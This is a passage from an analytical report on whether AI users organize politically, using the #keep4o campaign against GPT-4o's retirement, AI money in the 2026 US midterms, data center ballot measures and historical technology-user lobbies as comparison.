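The campaign objected that free users, who make up most of ChatGPT's audience, couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. This is a fair criticism of the 0.1 percent figure, but it doesn't change the number of GPT-4o users. If ChatGPT had 40 million paying subscribers, for example, 800,000 GPT-4o users would be 2 percent of them, which is more than 0.1 percent but still a small minority.

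A rate of 2.7 percent is high for a petition. Stop Killing Games collected valid signatures from less than 0.5 percent of European players. The GPT-4o campaign was small mainly because few people still used the model, and those who did seem to have cared about it a lot.

Much less happened offline. Users discussed street protests for several dates in early February, and some people demonstrated at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. On February 28, thirty-odd people held a vigil there with placards and several hundred paper cranes. Turnout is a poor measure of how users felt, because most live too far away to attend, but it suggests that the campaign could bring only a few people together in one place.

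The campaign also called a "Global Cancellation Strike" for February 13. Some users posted screenshots of their canceled subscriptions, but there is no reliable count of cancellations. Canceling costs OpenAI money, but it also gives the company less reason to heed those users' later complaints.

A separate consumer boycott, QuitGPT, claimed far more support. It said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), an article on a public relations site. The boycott was a protest against a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a super PAC supporting President Trump. The number comes from the organizers, and people can pledge without cancelling. QuitGPT's supporters wanted people to stop using the product that the GPT-4o campaign wanted to keep.

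### Two studies of the campaign

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o on X between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers coded every post by hand. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6 percent did both.

Lai then used word lists to see whether people who complained of losing a choice also wrote about their rights. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7 percent used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. Expressions of grief showed no clear link to lost choice. Among posts with the most forceful wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6 percent mentioned rights, but there were only 31 such posts.

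In its press release, the campaign presented these results as proof that users who lose a choice are twice as likely to join the resistance. The study can't show that, because every post in it already carried the campaign's hashtag, so it only compares protesters with one another. Its 381 accounts can't represent the millions of people who lost the model and posted nothing.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. Its dataset contains 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts per account. Posting peaked around the retirement in February and then gradually declined.

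Wu wrote the coding rules and had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, apply them. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility and 42 percent wanted it to restore or keep access. About 21 percent objected to changes in how the model behaved, and 20 percent wanted more control over which model they used. Only 4 percent asked for long-term preservation or a version they could run themselves, and 1 percent asked for compensation. (A post could make more than one demand.)

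None of Wu's categories counts calls for new laws, so the study can't show exactly how rare they were. Wu has checked the software's sorting of people's reasons against a human's on a sample of 200 posts, but has not yet checked its sorting of their demands. The campaign used a collection of exactly the same size as Wu's in its own case file three months earlier, so Wu may have had some connection with the campaign.

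*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the users' main complaint, that OpenAI's newer models had become less empathetic, and concluded that something else had changed. This finding matters more for judging whether the protest was justified than for predicting protest, because people organize over losses they believe they have suffered.

### Appeals to officials

The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (February 10, 2026) demanded that OpenAI restore GPT-4o, publish the model's weights and apologize. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with powerful enough computers could use them to run GPT-4o without OpenAI. The release also called on the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate Banking Committee to investigate whether the company had deceived its subscribers, but it did not ask for a law.

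Supporters also ran a survey for the justice departments of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. The press release reports 604 responses, and a later case file by the #Keep4o Community (2026) reports 645. According to the case file, 65 percent of respondents with disabilities called GPT-4o a significant or essential aid. Among those with health conditions or disabilities who had tried other models, 95 percent said none could replace it.

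People who answer a campaign's survey are likely to support the campaign, so these percentages don't describe GPT-4o users in general. The case file also compares the model's effect on mental health with that of antidepressants, but a survey without a control group can't support that comparison. The individual accounts still deserve attention. Some autistic users relied on the model to sort out their feelings and put their thoughts into words, according to a Forbes report that 量子位 cites, so they had more to lose than someone who merely preferred its tone.

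A petition called *Open Source GPT-4o* asked supporters to file complaints with the US Justice Department under the Americans with Disabilities Act, arguing that the model had served as assistive technology. It had 1,234 signatures the day after the model's retirement, according to its organizer (Damore, 2026, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*). Disabled users ran these efforts themselves, and the campaign's case file lists no established disability organization as a supporter. By contrast, existing organizations of blind people took up the cause at once when Amazon let publishers switch off the Kindle's read-aloud feature in 2009.

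In Europe the campaign turned to consumer law. #keep4o's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026) shows subscribers how to complain to OpenAI and then to their national consumer center, where mediation is voluntary. The guide relies on an EU directive that requires a company changing a digital service to warn customers and, if the change harms them more than slightly, let them leave free of charge. Subscribers can use the guide's template letter to request GPT-4o's return or a partial refund. The part of the directive the guide relies on doesn't guarantee either, and the right to leave adds little for someone who can already cancel a monthly subscription.

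The campaign reached the United Nations, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a user's post on a Google forum, reports that the public database of submissions included one about Keep4o. According to IT-Online, the UN received more than 1,500 submissions. The meeting had no power to make OpenAI do anything. The user wanted Google to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its older models, so OpenAI's customers were not the only ones with this grievance.

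Nearly all of these appeals relied on existing law or asked officials to look into the matter. One volunteer can write a complaint or a submission, but a bill needs a sponsor and months of attention. Xing Ying's petition, *Preserve GPT-4o as Global AI Heritage*, came closest to requesting new public policy. It asked governments and international bodies to help create a fund to preserve the model, and gathered 1,233 signatures.

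### What remained by late 2026

The campaign's demands became more modest as the year went on. In May the campaign proposed in its case file that OpenAI sell access to an unchanging GPT-4o as an extra subscription with a daily usage limit. In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version or, failing that, to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October.

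By October 11 the petition had 23,930 signatures, and a newer one asking for the weights had 472, according to 量子位. Supporters were still posting every day, and one had just published another plan for preserving the model. The campaign had an archive of more than 1,300 testimonies and many committed volunteers, but no visible paid staff or dues. It was roughly where Stop Killing Games was before that campaign began setting up permanent organizations, but with about a sixtieth as many signatures.

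Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, and some users had built their own chat programs with it. On October 14 OpenAI announced that it would shut down the last standard versions of the model on the interface on January 14, 2027. The shutdown may revive the protest, but it will affect fewer people than the retirement from ChatGPT did.

OpenAI's competitors may also make a lobby seem less necessary. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. It also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying customers after formally retiring it. Campaigners cite this as the example OpenAI should follow. If other companies adopt similar policies to attract customers, users could get much of what they want without a law.

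### Users of companion apps

Users of Replika, an app for creating AI companions, had a similar fight in 2023. That February, Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company behind the app to stop processing Italians' data, and the company removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Lai cites research in which users compared the change to their companion's death. Users led a protest online, and in March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February, which removed much of the protesters' reason to organize.

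The companion app Soulmate shut down later that year, and some of its users tried to recreate their companions on other services. Lai argues that many GPT-4o users could only protest, because they thought their companion's character depended on that particular model. Some GPT-4o users did try to build substitutes, however.

Users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, have had more to protest about. In 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and proposed to sell its users' chats, which include private conversations about self-harm and mental illness. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the data came from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

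The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in court. At their urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to review the sale. In early December, Character.AI announced that the winning bidder would receive user data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. Public officials led this effort, and they had good reason to act for people too young to vote or sign a contract. Adult users also had an interest in the outcome, but they did not form an organization to pursue it.

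### Developers, computing rights and AI rights

The clearest legislative threat to a group of AI users was a 2024 California bill, SB 1047. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Many developers build products on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They feared that Meta and other companies would stop releasing such models if the law held those companies responsible for what others did with them.

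Individual programmers and academics spoke out against the bill, but companies and investors had the money and the connections. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and the startup investor Y Combinator organized a letter from the founders of more than 100 young companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Like the repair shops that campaigned against manufacturers, the developers had businesses that depended on something another company supplied, but they had suppliers on their side.

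Other campaigners want to protect computer use before anyone restricts it. In April 2025 Montana passed the first "right to compute" law, which requires state restrictions on owning or using computers for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, promoted the idea with state senator Daniel Zolnikov. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts conservative model bills, later offered a version to other states. AI users in Montana thus gained some legal protection without lobbying for it. The law could help someone who runs an AI model at home, but it could also help the owners of data centers, which became an election issue in 2026.

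Groups for AI rights overlap with the GPT-4o campaign because they too object to companies deleting models. The United Foundation of AI Rights, which the Texas businessman Michael Samadi says he founded with a chatbot, aims to protect AI systems themselves. Such a group is not a user lobby, even if most of its human members use AI. It would side with users in a fight over retiring a model, but might oppose them if it wanted to limit what people are allowed to make a model do.

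### Who led, and what they asked for

| Group | Who led | Demands on a company | Demands on government |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o users | Users, later joined by a digital rights group | Restore the model, sell access to it or publish its weights | Investigate OpenAI and enforce existing law; one small petition sought a preservation fund |
| Replika users, 2023 | Users | Restore erotic roleplay | No organized demand |
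| Character.AI users | State attorneys general | Protect chats in the bankruptcy sale | The states asked a court, not a legislature |
| Disabled users of GPT-4o | Users | Keep the model as an accessibility aid | Enforce disability law |
| Open-model developers, 2024 | Companies and investors | None | Reject SB 1047 |
| Right to compute | A think tank and legislators | None | Pass laws limiting restrictions on computing |
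| AI rights groups | Third parties | Stop deleting models | Give AI systems legal protection |

The users who organized themselves mostly made demands on companies, while firms and think tanks lobbied legislatures. The most likely reason is that each of the users' losses came from a company's decision, which the company could quickly reverse. Replika's owner partly reversed its decision the following month, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days in August 2025, which gave users some reason to appeal to the company first.

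### The five dates for AI users

| Event | Date | Basis and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Mass use | 2023 | The year Pew found that more than one American adult in ten had tried ChatGPT |
| First user organization | None clearly qualifies | The GPT-4o campaign began in 2025 but had not become a standing organization by October 2026 |
| First serious threat | 2023 for Replika users, 2024 for open-model developers, 2025 for ChatGPT users | Removal of a feature, a state bill and removal of a model; no bill has threatened to take chatbots away from most adults |
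| First political arm | None | The GPT-4o campaign appealed to regulators and a Senate committee, but it has no lobbying operation and does not rate candidates or spend on elections |
| First policy win | None by early December 2026 | OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 was a company's concession; companies led the fight against SB 1047, and a think tank promoted Montana's law |

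## AI money and opposition to AI in the 2026 elections

By November 2026, AI companies, AI safety groups and opponents of the industry were all spending on American elections, but AI users still had no political arm. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the midterms, less than half of what the crypto industry spent. None of these super PACs grew out of an organization of AI users.

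### Leading the Future and the crypto campaign

The industry's largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single federal AI law that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Like Fairshake, it has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

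Leading the Future also took people from the crypto campaign. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake. The other, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose vice president ran Stand With Crypto. Chris Lehane, the Coinbase board member who talked of inventing a crypto voting bloc, runs global affairs at OpenAI and helped found the network.

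The advertising was familiar too. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an ad that American Mission spent about $372,000 to air for Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House in Texas. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI.

These methods suited crypto better than AI. Weigel (2025) pointed out in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Fairshake promoted a product few Americans own. Most voters had no strong opinion about it, so a politician could take the industry's side with little political risk. AI, however, already had angry opponents in both parties by late 2025.

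The network had less to spend than it implied. In April 2026 it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but Citation Needed counts $75.1 million raised by its super PACs. Undisclosed donations to its nonprofit may explain much of the gap. Donor support also weakened. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and that the main super PAC received no new donations from July through September.

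### Did Build American AI recruit users?

The nonprofit Build American AI does not have to name its donors. It launched in late 2025 to run policy ads, and in February 2026 it announced that it had more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates". The group said these advocates were calling congressional offices, signing petitions and writing to Congress, but not donating, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026).

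Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* checked the claim against Google's and Meta's advertising data. By early March, the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads that asked people for their contact details. The ads got 10 to 12 million views and seem to have produced most of the list, at about a dollar per name and one name for every 20 to 24 views.

The group recruited people, but there is little sign that it recruited them as AI users. In its ads, it asked viewers to help the American industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home, not to protect a service they relied on. Some ads, such as one with the line "Congress must act now", could even have attracted people who want more regulation. Someone on the group's list may never have opened a chatbot, whereas the crypto holders who join Stand With Crypto already own crypto.

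The list may still be useful to the industry. Transformer argues that Stand With Crypto's numbers helped shift discussion from what a few executives wanted to the "crypto voter". Build American AI also sent candidates a questionnaire, which could be a first step toward grading them. It apparently paid for some of its support on social media. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found a post that was labeled as an ad and named the group. Most posts in the wider set of campaigns it investigated were not labeled as ads.

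By August 2026, Build American AI had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign for data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI models. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the campaign would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Companies are leading this mobilization, which began with suppliers' money.

### Public First and the populist groups

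Public First, a rival network, began a few months after Leading the Future. It wants binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI, because its supporters think these systems could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. When it announced the first $20 million, the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU (2026).

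Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network himself, and some of the company's researchers donated to the network's super PACs. Public First has affiliates for both parties. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

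AI suppliers and their executives paid for opposing campaigns, whereas crypto companies had mostly wanted the same laws and so could pay for one. Public First Action says it is fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor was worth $380 billion by early 2026.

Two populist groups on the left worked to make the AI industry's support a liability for politicians. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI company employees and from organizations of teachers and professors. These organizations already had members and dues, so they could enter AI politics without first solving Olson's collective action problem. Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. On the right, the activist Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, which planned rallies against data centers in five states, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing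 a fight they didn't see coming*.

### What the money achieved

| Side | Main groups | Spending on races | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Leading the Future | $27.9 million | Lost all three races that Gage counts as competitive |
| Safety | Public First | $44.4 million, including the populists | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Populist | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | Included above | Every candidate they opposed lost |

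These are Gage's figures as of November 6. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker, which puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. On either count, the industry's opponents spent heavily enough that nobody can blame its losses on a lack of competition.

Leading the Future and Public First spent most of their money in the primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending and found that, by late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

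Their biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for large AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, was no friendlier to AI companies. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of the companies. Fortune (2026) concluded after the primary that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

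In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to Stan, though Gage finds only $3.2 million in federal records. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, so a Republican's defeat is weak evidence about the effect of AI money. Public First's results are more informative because the same network supported candidates of both parties. The Democrats it backed won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, while the Republicans it backed lost in Texas, Alabama and Florida. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the main exception. If the network's money or message had decided these races, its Republicans should have done better.

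The race in Florida's 25th district supports the same conclusion. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz, the industry's candidate, won.

The two populist groups opposed ten different candidates, all of whom lost. Their record is counted as 11 for 11 because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. The national swing can't easily explain his defeat, but one race is very little evidence of the groups' influence.

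Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI "boosters" on the magazine's scorecard. Showing that boosters were more likely to lose requires comparing them with Republicans who kept their seats. If about 87 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, then boosters were no more likely to lose than anyone else in their party.

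### The vote on data centers

Voters opposed data centers much more clearly on local ballots. Across ten states, 41 measures dealt with data centers, nearly half of them in Ohio, and 40 went against development. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other projects.

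The measures varied in strength. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large data centers seeking tax breaks.

The figure of 40 out of 41 overstates how a typical town would vote, because a data center usually reaches the ballot after residents have begun to fight over it. Even so, in a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community.

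In Wilson's terms, a data center has concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. People nearby worry about electricity bills and water, while the benefit to AI users is spread across the country. Many of those neighbors presumably use AI too, but they can vote against a data center without losing access to their chatbot. When a pollster told focus groups that data centers support services such as GPS navigation and Netflix, some participants replied that these already worked fine and asked why more data centers were needed.

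That could change if restrictions make AI scarcer or more expensive. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors the day after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in US data center capacity. Even then, users would notice higher prices or slower service, but few would connect them to a vote in Ohio.

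### How 56 percent and 1 percent can both be right

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in the Republican polling firm Cygnal's results on what drove people's votes, AI ranked last, at 1 percent. CoinDesk's crypto poll showed a similar gap between the share of voters who called crypto important and the share who ranked it first.

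NBC's respondents could call any number of issues major. If each voter calls six out of ten issues major, the average issue scores 60 percent. If each voter must pick only one, the average falls to 10 percent, and an issue that nearly everyone ranks third or fourth may score close to zero. The 56 percent therefore means little without the scores for other issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports from exit polls that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. This may not be independent confirmation, because NBC and CBS have shared an exit poll in past elections.

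The topics also overlap. Someone angry that a data center might raise their electricity bill could call data centers a major factor but choose the cost of living as the main one. In an October NBC poll, cost-of-living concerns came first and 3 percent of voters named data centers as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

The low figures are better for predicting votes. According to CBS News, most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, although campaigns may have used those ads in harder races.

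An issue can influence politicians without changing many votes. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused new grid approvals for data centers and wanted companies to pay for their own infrastructure. He still lost to a Democrat who had also taken a hard line, and Republicans running for governor in Ohio and Georgia lost too, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). When both candidates oppose data centers, voters who share that view have no reason to switch parties over the issue.

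### Do people who use AI oppose regulation?

Many Americans have tried AI without wanting more of it. Pew found that 34 percent of American adults had tried ChatGPT by early 2025. Weigel reported that in an Edelman poll that November, only 17 percent of Americans wanted greater use of AI in everyday life. Even if all of that 17 percent had tried ChatGPT, they would be at most half of those who had.

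Opponents of data centers must also include many AI users. If half of adults now use AI, for example, and seven in ten oppose a data center nearby, at least 20 percent of adults do both, which is two in five users. The true share is probably higher, because 20 percent is the smallest possible overlap.

People who work closely with AI don't always oppose regulation. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave money to groups that want stricter rules. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that even skilled programmers among the university's students feared that AI would displace them. These groups are unusual, but they show that heavy use can make people more worried about AI as well as more attached to it.

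This evidence is all indirect. To test the question properly, researchers would need to ask the same people how often they use AI and which laws they support, then compare users with non-users of the same age and party. On present evidence, it would be a mistake to count AI users as opponents of regulation.

### The case for a pro-AI majority

Some supporters of AI think they can still build a constituency. Writers in City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, base their case on work by the polling firm Echelon Insights, which sorted Americans into seven groups by their views of 13 industries. They see a natural base in two groups that like AI and together make up 30 percent of voters. A third group, the "Center-Left Abundance" voters, adds 12 percent and is only slightly negative about AI. The largest group, "Passive Youth", makes up 18 percent and is skeptical but not deeply opposed.

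If supporters won over all of the center-left group, they would have 42 percent and still need nearly half of the Passive Youth for a majority. That is possible, but the Passive Youth are skeptical even though young adults are more likely than older ones to use chatbots, which counts against the view that familiarity produces support.

The writers want to tell these voters that AI gives ordinary people and small firms abilities they could not afford before. They cite a study in which customer support workers with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour, and the least experienced and least skilled resolved 34 percent more. They would also remove obstacles to building power lines and data centers, but accept that developers must show nearby communities a local benefit.

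This argument could win votes for a friendly candidate or a ballot measure, but it is less likely to build a lobby because the benefits are spread across so many people. A worker who becomes 34 percent more productive may also wonder whether the employer will need as many workers. The owner of a small business that depends on AI has more to lose, much as independent repair shops did.

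## Which conditions the organized cases share

Of 21 groups of technology users, not counting AI users, 12 acquired a political arm at some point. Only six of these clearly built a lasting lobby of their own: gun owners, cyclists, motorists, amateur radio operators, Swedish file-sharers and vapers. Businesses led the political arms of four others. The last two are both groups of game players, one with a small association and the other with a campaign too new to judge.

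In the table, many mass-use dates are estimates, and "or" marks a disputed date. A minus sign means the political arm came first. "Not reached" means fewer than one adult in ten has used the technology regularly.

| Users | Mass use | First organization | First serious threat | Political arm | First policy win | Years from mass use to arm | Years from threat to arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
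| Gun owners | 18th century | 1871 | 1911 | Mid-1920s, or 1975 | 1934 | 125 or more | About 15, or 64 |
| Cyclists | 1890s | 1880 | Late 1870s | 1880 | 1893 | About −10 | Under 5 |
| Motorists | 1920s | 1899 | About 1899 | 1899 to 1902 | 1916, jointly | About −20 | 0 to 3 |
| Amateur radio operators | Not reached | By 1910 | 1910 | 1910, or 1918 | 1910 | Does not apply | 0, or 8 |
| File-sharers (Sweden) | Early 2000s | 2003 (Piratbyrån, a campaign group) | 2005 | 2006 | 2012, jointly | About 5 | Under 1 |
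| Vapers | Not reached | 2009 | 2009 | 2009 | None clear | Does not apply | Under 1 |
| Game players, 2006 | 1980s | 2006 | Early 2000s | 2006 | 2011, jointly | About 20 | About 5 |
| Game players, 2024 | 2010s | 2024 | 2023, or 2000s | 2024 | None | About 10 | 1, or about 20 |
| Crypto holders | 2021 | 2012 | 2015 | 2023, or 2014 | 2025, jointly | 2, or −7 | 8, or −1 |
| Owners seeking repair | 1980s | 2013 (businesses) | 2010 | 2014 | 2022, jointly | About 30 | 4 |
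| Video recorder owners | About 1984 | 1981 (businesses) | 1981 | 1981 | 1984, jointly | About −3 | 0 |
| Satellite dish owners | Not reached | 1980 (businesses) | 1986 | 1980 | 1984, jointly | Does not apply | −6 |
| Ride-hailing customers | 2015 | None | 2015 | None | None | None after 11 | None after 11 |
| Smartphone owners | About 2010 | None | 2012 | None | None | None after 16 | None after 14 |
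| Social media users | Mid-2000s | None clear | 2020 | None | None | None after 20 | None after 6 |
| E-reader owners | About 2011 | None | 2009 | None | None | None after 15 | None after 17 |
| 3D printer owners | Not reached | Clubs, no clear date | 2023 | None | None | Does not apply | None after 3 |
| Light bulb users | Early 20th century | None | 2007 | None | None | None after about 100 | None after 19 |
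| CB radio users | 1970s | 1962 | None | None | None | None after 50 | Does not apply |
| Smart speaker owners | Late 2010s | None | None | None | None | None after 8 | Does not apply |
| Microwave oven owners | About 1980 | None | None | None | None | None after 46 | Does not apply |
| AI users | 2023 | None clear | 2023 to 2025 | None | None | None after 3 | None after 1 to 3 |

When a technology reached mass use hardly helps to predict when its users will organize. Motorists had a lobby about 20 years before mass use, while gun owners waited more than a century after it. The time between the first serious threat and the creation of a political arm varies much less. In ten of the twelve cases, it was eight years or less. Even without gun owners, who widen both ranges, the interval from mass use varies by about 50 years and the interval from the threat by only 14.

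These short intervals come only from groups that organized. Six other groups faced a serious threat and still have no political organization, including e-reader owners after 17 years. A threat is therefore a better guide to when users will organize than to whether they will. Hindsight may also make the intervals look shorter than they were, because anyone who knows when a lobby began will tend to look for a threat shortly before it. Publishers had been switching off online games since the 2000s, and counting from then would make the players' interval about 20 years instead of one.

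### Threats and money

All twelve groups with a political arm faced a serious threat at some point, and the three groups that never faced one have no lobby. This is suggestive, but three cases are very few, and if threats made no difference, all three would still be among the nine groups without a lobby about 6 percent of the time. Two of the twelve also fit the pattern less well. The satellite lobby began six years before HBO scrambled its signal, and the adults who joined the game players' association in 2006 would have lost nothing under laws that restricted sales to minors. A threat still looks close to necessary, but it is not sufficient, because six of the nine groups without a lobby also faced one.

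*Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism* (Miller and Krosnick, 2004) describes an experiment that shows how hard it is to turn a threat into support. For the experiment, an abortion rights group in Ohio mailed one of three letters to 9,000 women registered as Democrats who were not members of the group. One letter warned that Congress might take rights away, another said Congress might extend them, and a control letter did neither. All three asked for a donation and invited the reader to sign a postcard to President Clinton.

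| Letter | Women it reached | Donors | Signed the postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 2,530 | 11 | 0.91 percent |
| Opportunity | 2,559 | 10 | 1.52 percent |
| Control | 2,589 | 6 | 1.08 percent |

Miller and Krosnick concluded that the threat increased donations and the opportunity did not. But the number of donors differed by only one between the two letters, so the experiment can't show that threats raise more money than opportunities. Their earlier surveys are better evidence for that, because people who perceived a threat gave more. *Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism* reports that warnings about losses can discourage people from becoming active, even though they often move public opinion more than promises of gains. A threat could therefore make many users angry without making them join anything.

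The organized cases do not share a large financial stake for each user. When HBO began scrambling its signal, a dish owner had to pay about $550 in the first year to keep watching. The proposed royalty on video recorders would have cost a new owner about $30. Businesses ended up running both lobbies. Vapers had little money at stake but built dozens of their own groups, because many believed vaping had saved their lives.

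Higher personal costs may not even help with recruitment. *When Does Self Interest Motivate Political Engagement* reports that material self-interest can affect opinions and participation differently, and that people's sense of what they can afford depends on context. Someone who has just learned that a law will cost them $500 might oppose it more strongly but feel less able to donate. The organized groups more often had a minority with a great deal to lose, whether a business, their health or their main pastime.

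### Identity, clubs and sponsors

A shared identity helps get people to act. Lacombe and Howat found that people with a stronger gun-owner identity were more likely to act against gun regulation, whether or not they owned a gun. Cyclists, radio amateurs and vapers also had some sense of being a distinct group. But people mostly joined the American Automobile Association (AAA) for practical help, and the repair campaign organized without any common identity among owners. CB users had their own slang and nicknames but did not form a lobby.

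Identity is also hard to use in a forecast because a lobby can help build it, as the National Rifle Association (NRA) did through its magazine. An organization may have spent years working on a strong identity before an outsider notices it.

The NRA's leaders seem to have considered more than their own members' interests. *NRA-ILA Was Founded for You* (2021), an article in the NRA magazine *America's 1st Freedom*, recounts that a Justice Department official offered in 1934 to exempt NRA members from the National Firearms Act, and that the NRA refused. By Olson's logic it should have accepted, since an exemption would have been a far better reason to join than a surplus army rifle. The story deserves some caution because it flatters the NRA, which published it.

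Existing clubs made organizing easier. Four of the six lasting lobbies grew out of them: those of gun owners, cyclists, motorists and radio amateurs. But CB users and 3D printer owners also had clubs, and they did not form lasting lobbies. A sponsor with money was not enough either. Uber and TikTok could easily have paid for a permanent users' organization, but they only wanted users to send messages to politicians.

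*Resources and Agendas* (2021) restates Walker's finding that groups depend either on an existing membership or on patronage and similar resources, which suggests testing clubs and sponsors together. Eight of the twelve groups fit this pattern, four through clubs and four through businesses. The four exceptions are the two groups of game players, the Swedish file-sharers and the vapers. All of them formed their political arms in 2006 or later, found supporters online and ran on little money. The internet seems to have made it much cheaper to find supporters, but groups still have to find money to pay a staff.

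Researchers disagree about how much sponsors matter. In Walker's survey, 68 percent of the citizen groups founded after 1945 had start-up gifts from individuals and 39 percent had grants from foundations. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* draws on a survey of founders and rejects any strong version of his argument that sponsors matter. Most of the groups did not form at a sponsor's request, and many could not trace their origins to either a sponsor or a disturbance. Both findings can be true, because a founder can have the idea first and find a donor later. But if determined founders start most groups, it is harder to predict from outside conditions when groups will form.

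On this evidence, a club network or a sponsor was close to necessary to start a group before the internet. Now it only helps in starting one, but it is still important for building a group with a substantial budget.

### Legal and constitutional claims

Users of a technology have organized without relying on a constitutional claim. Gun owners can appeal to the Second Amendment, but the NRA was already lobbying by 1934, when its president told Congress that he had not studied the firearms bill from a constitutional angle. Motorists, radio amateurs and repair shops organized without a comparable claim. TikTok's users had a free speech claim, which the Supreme Court rejected, and they formed no lasting organization.

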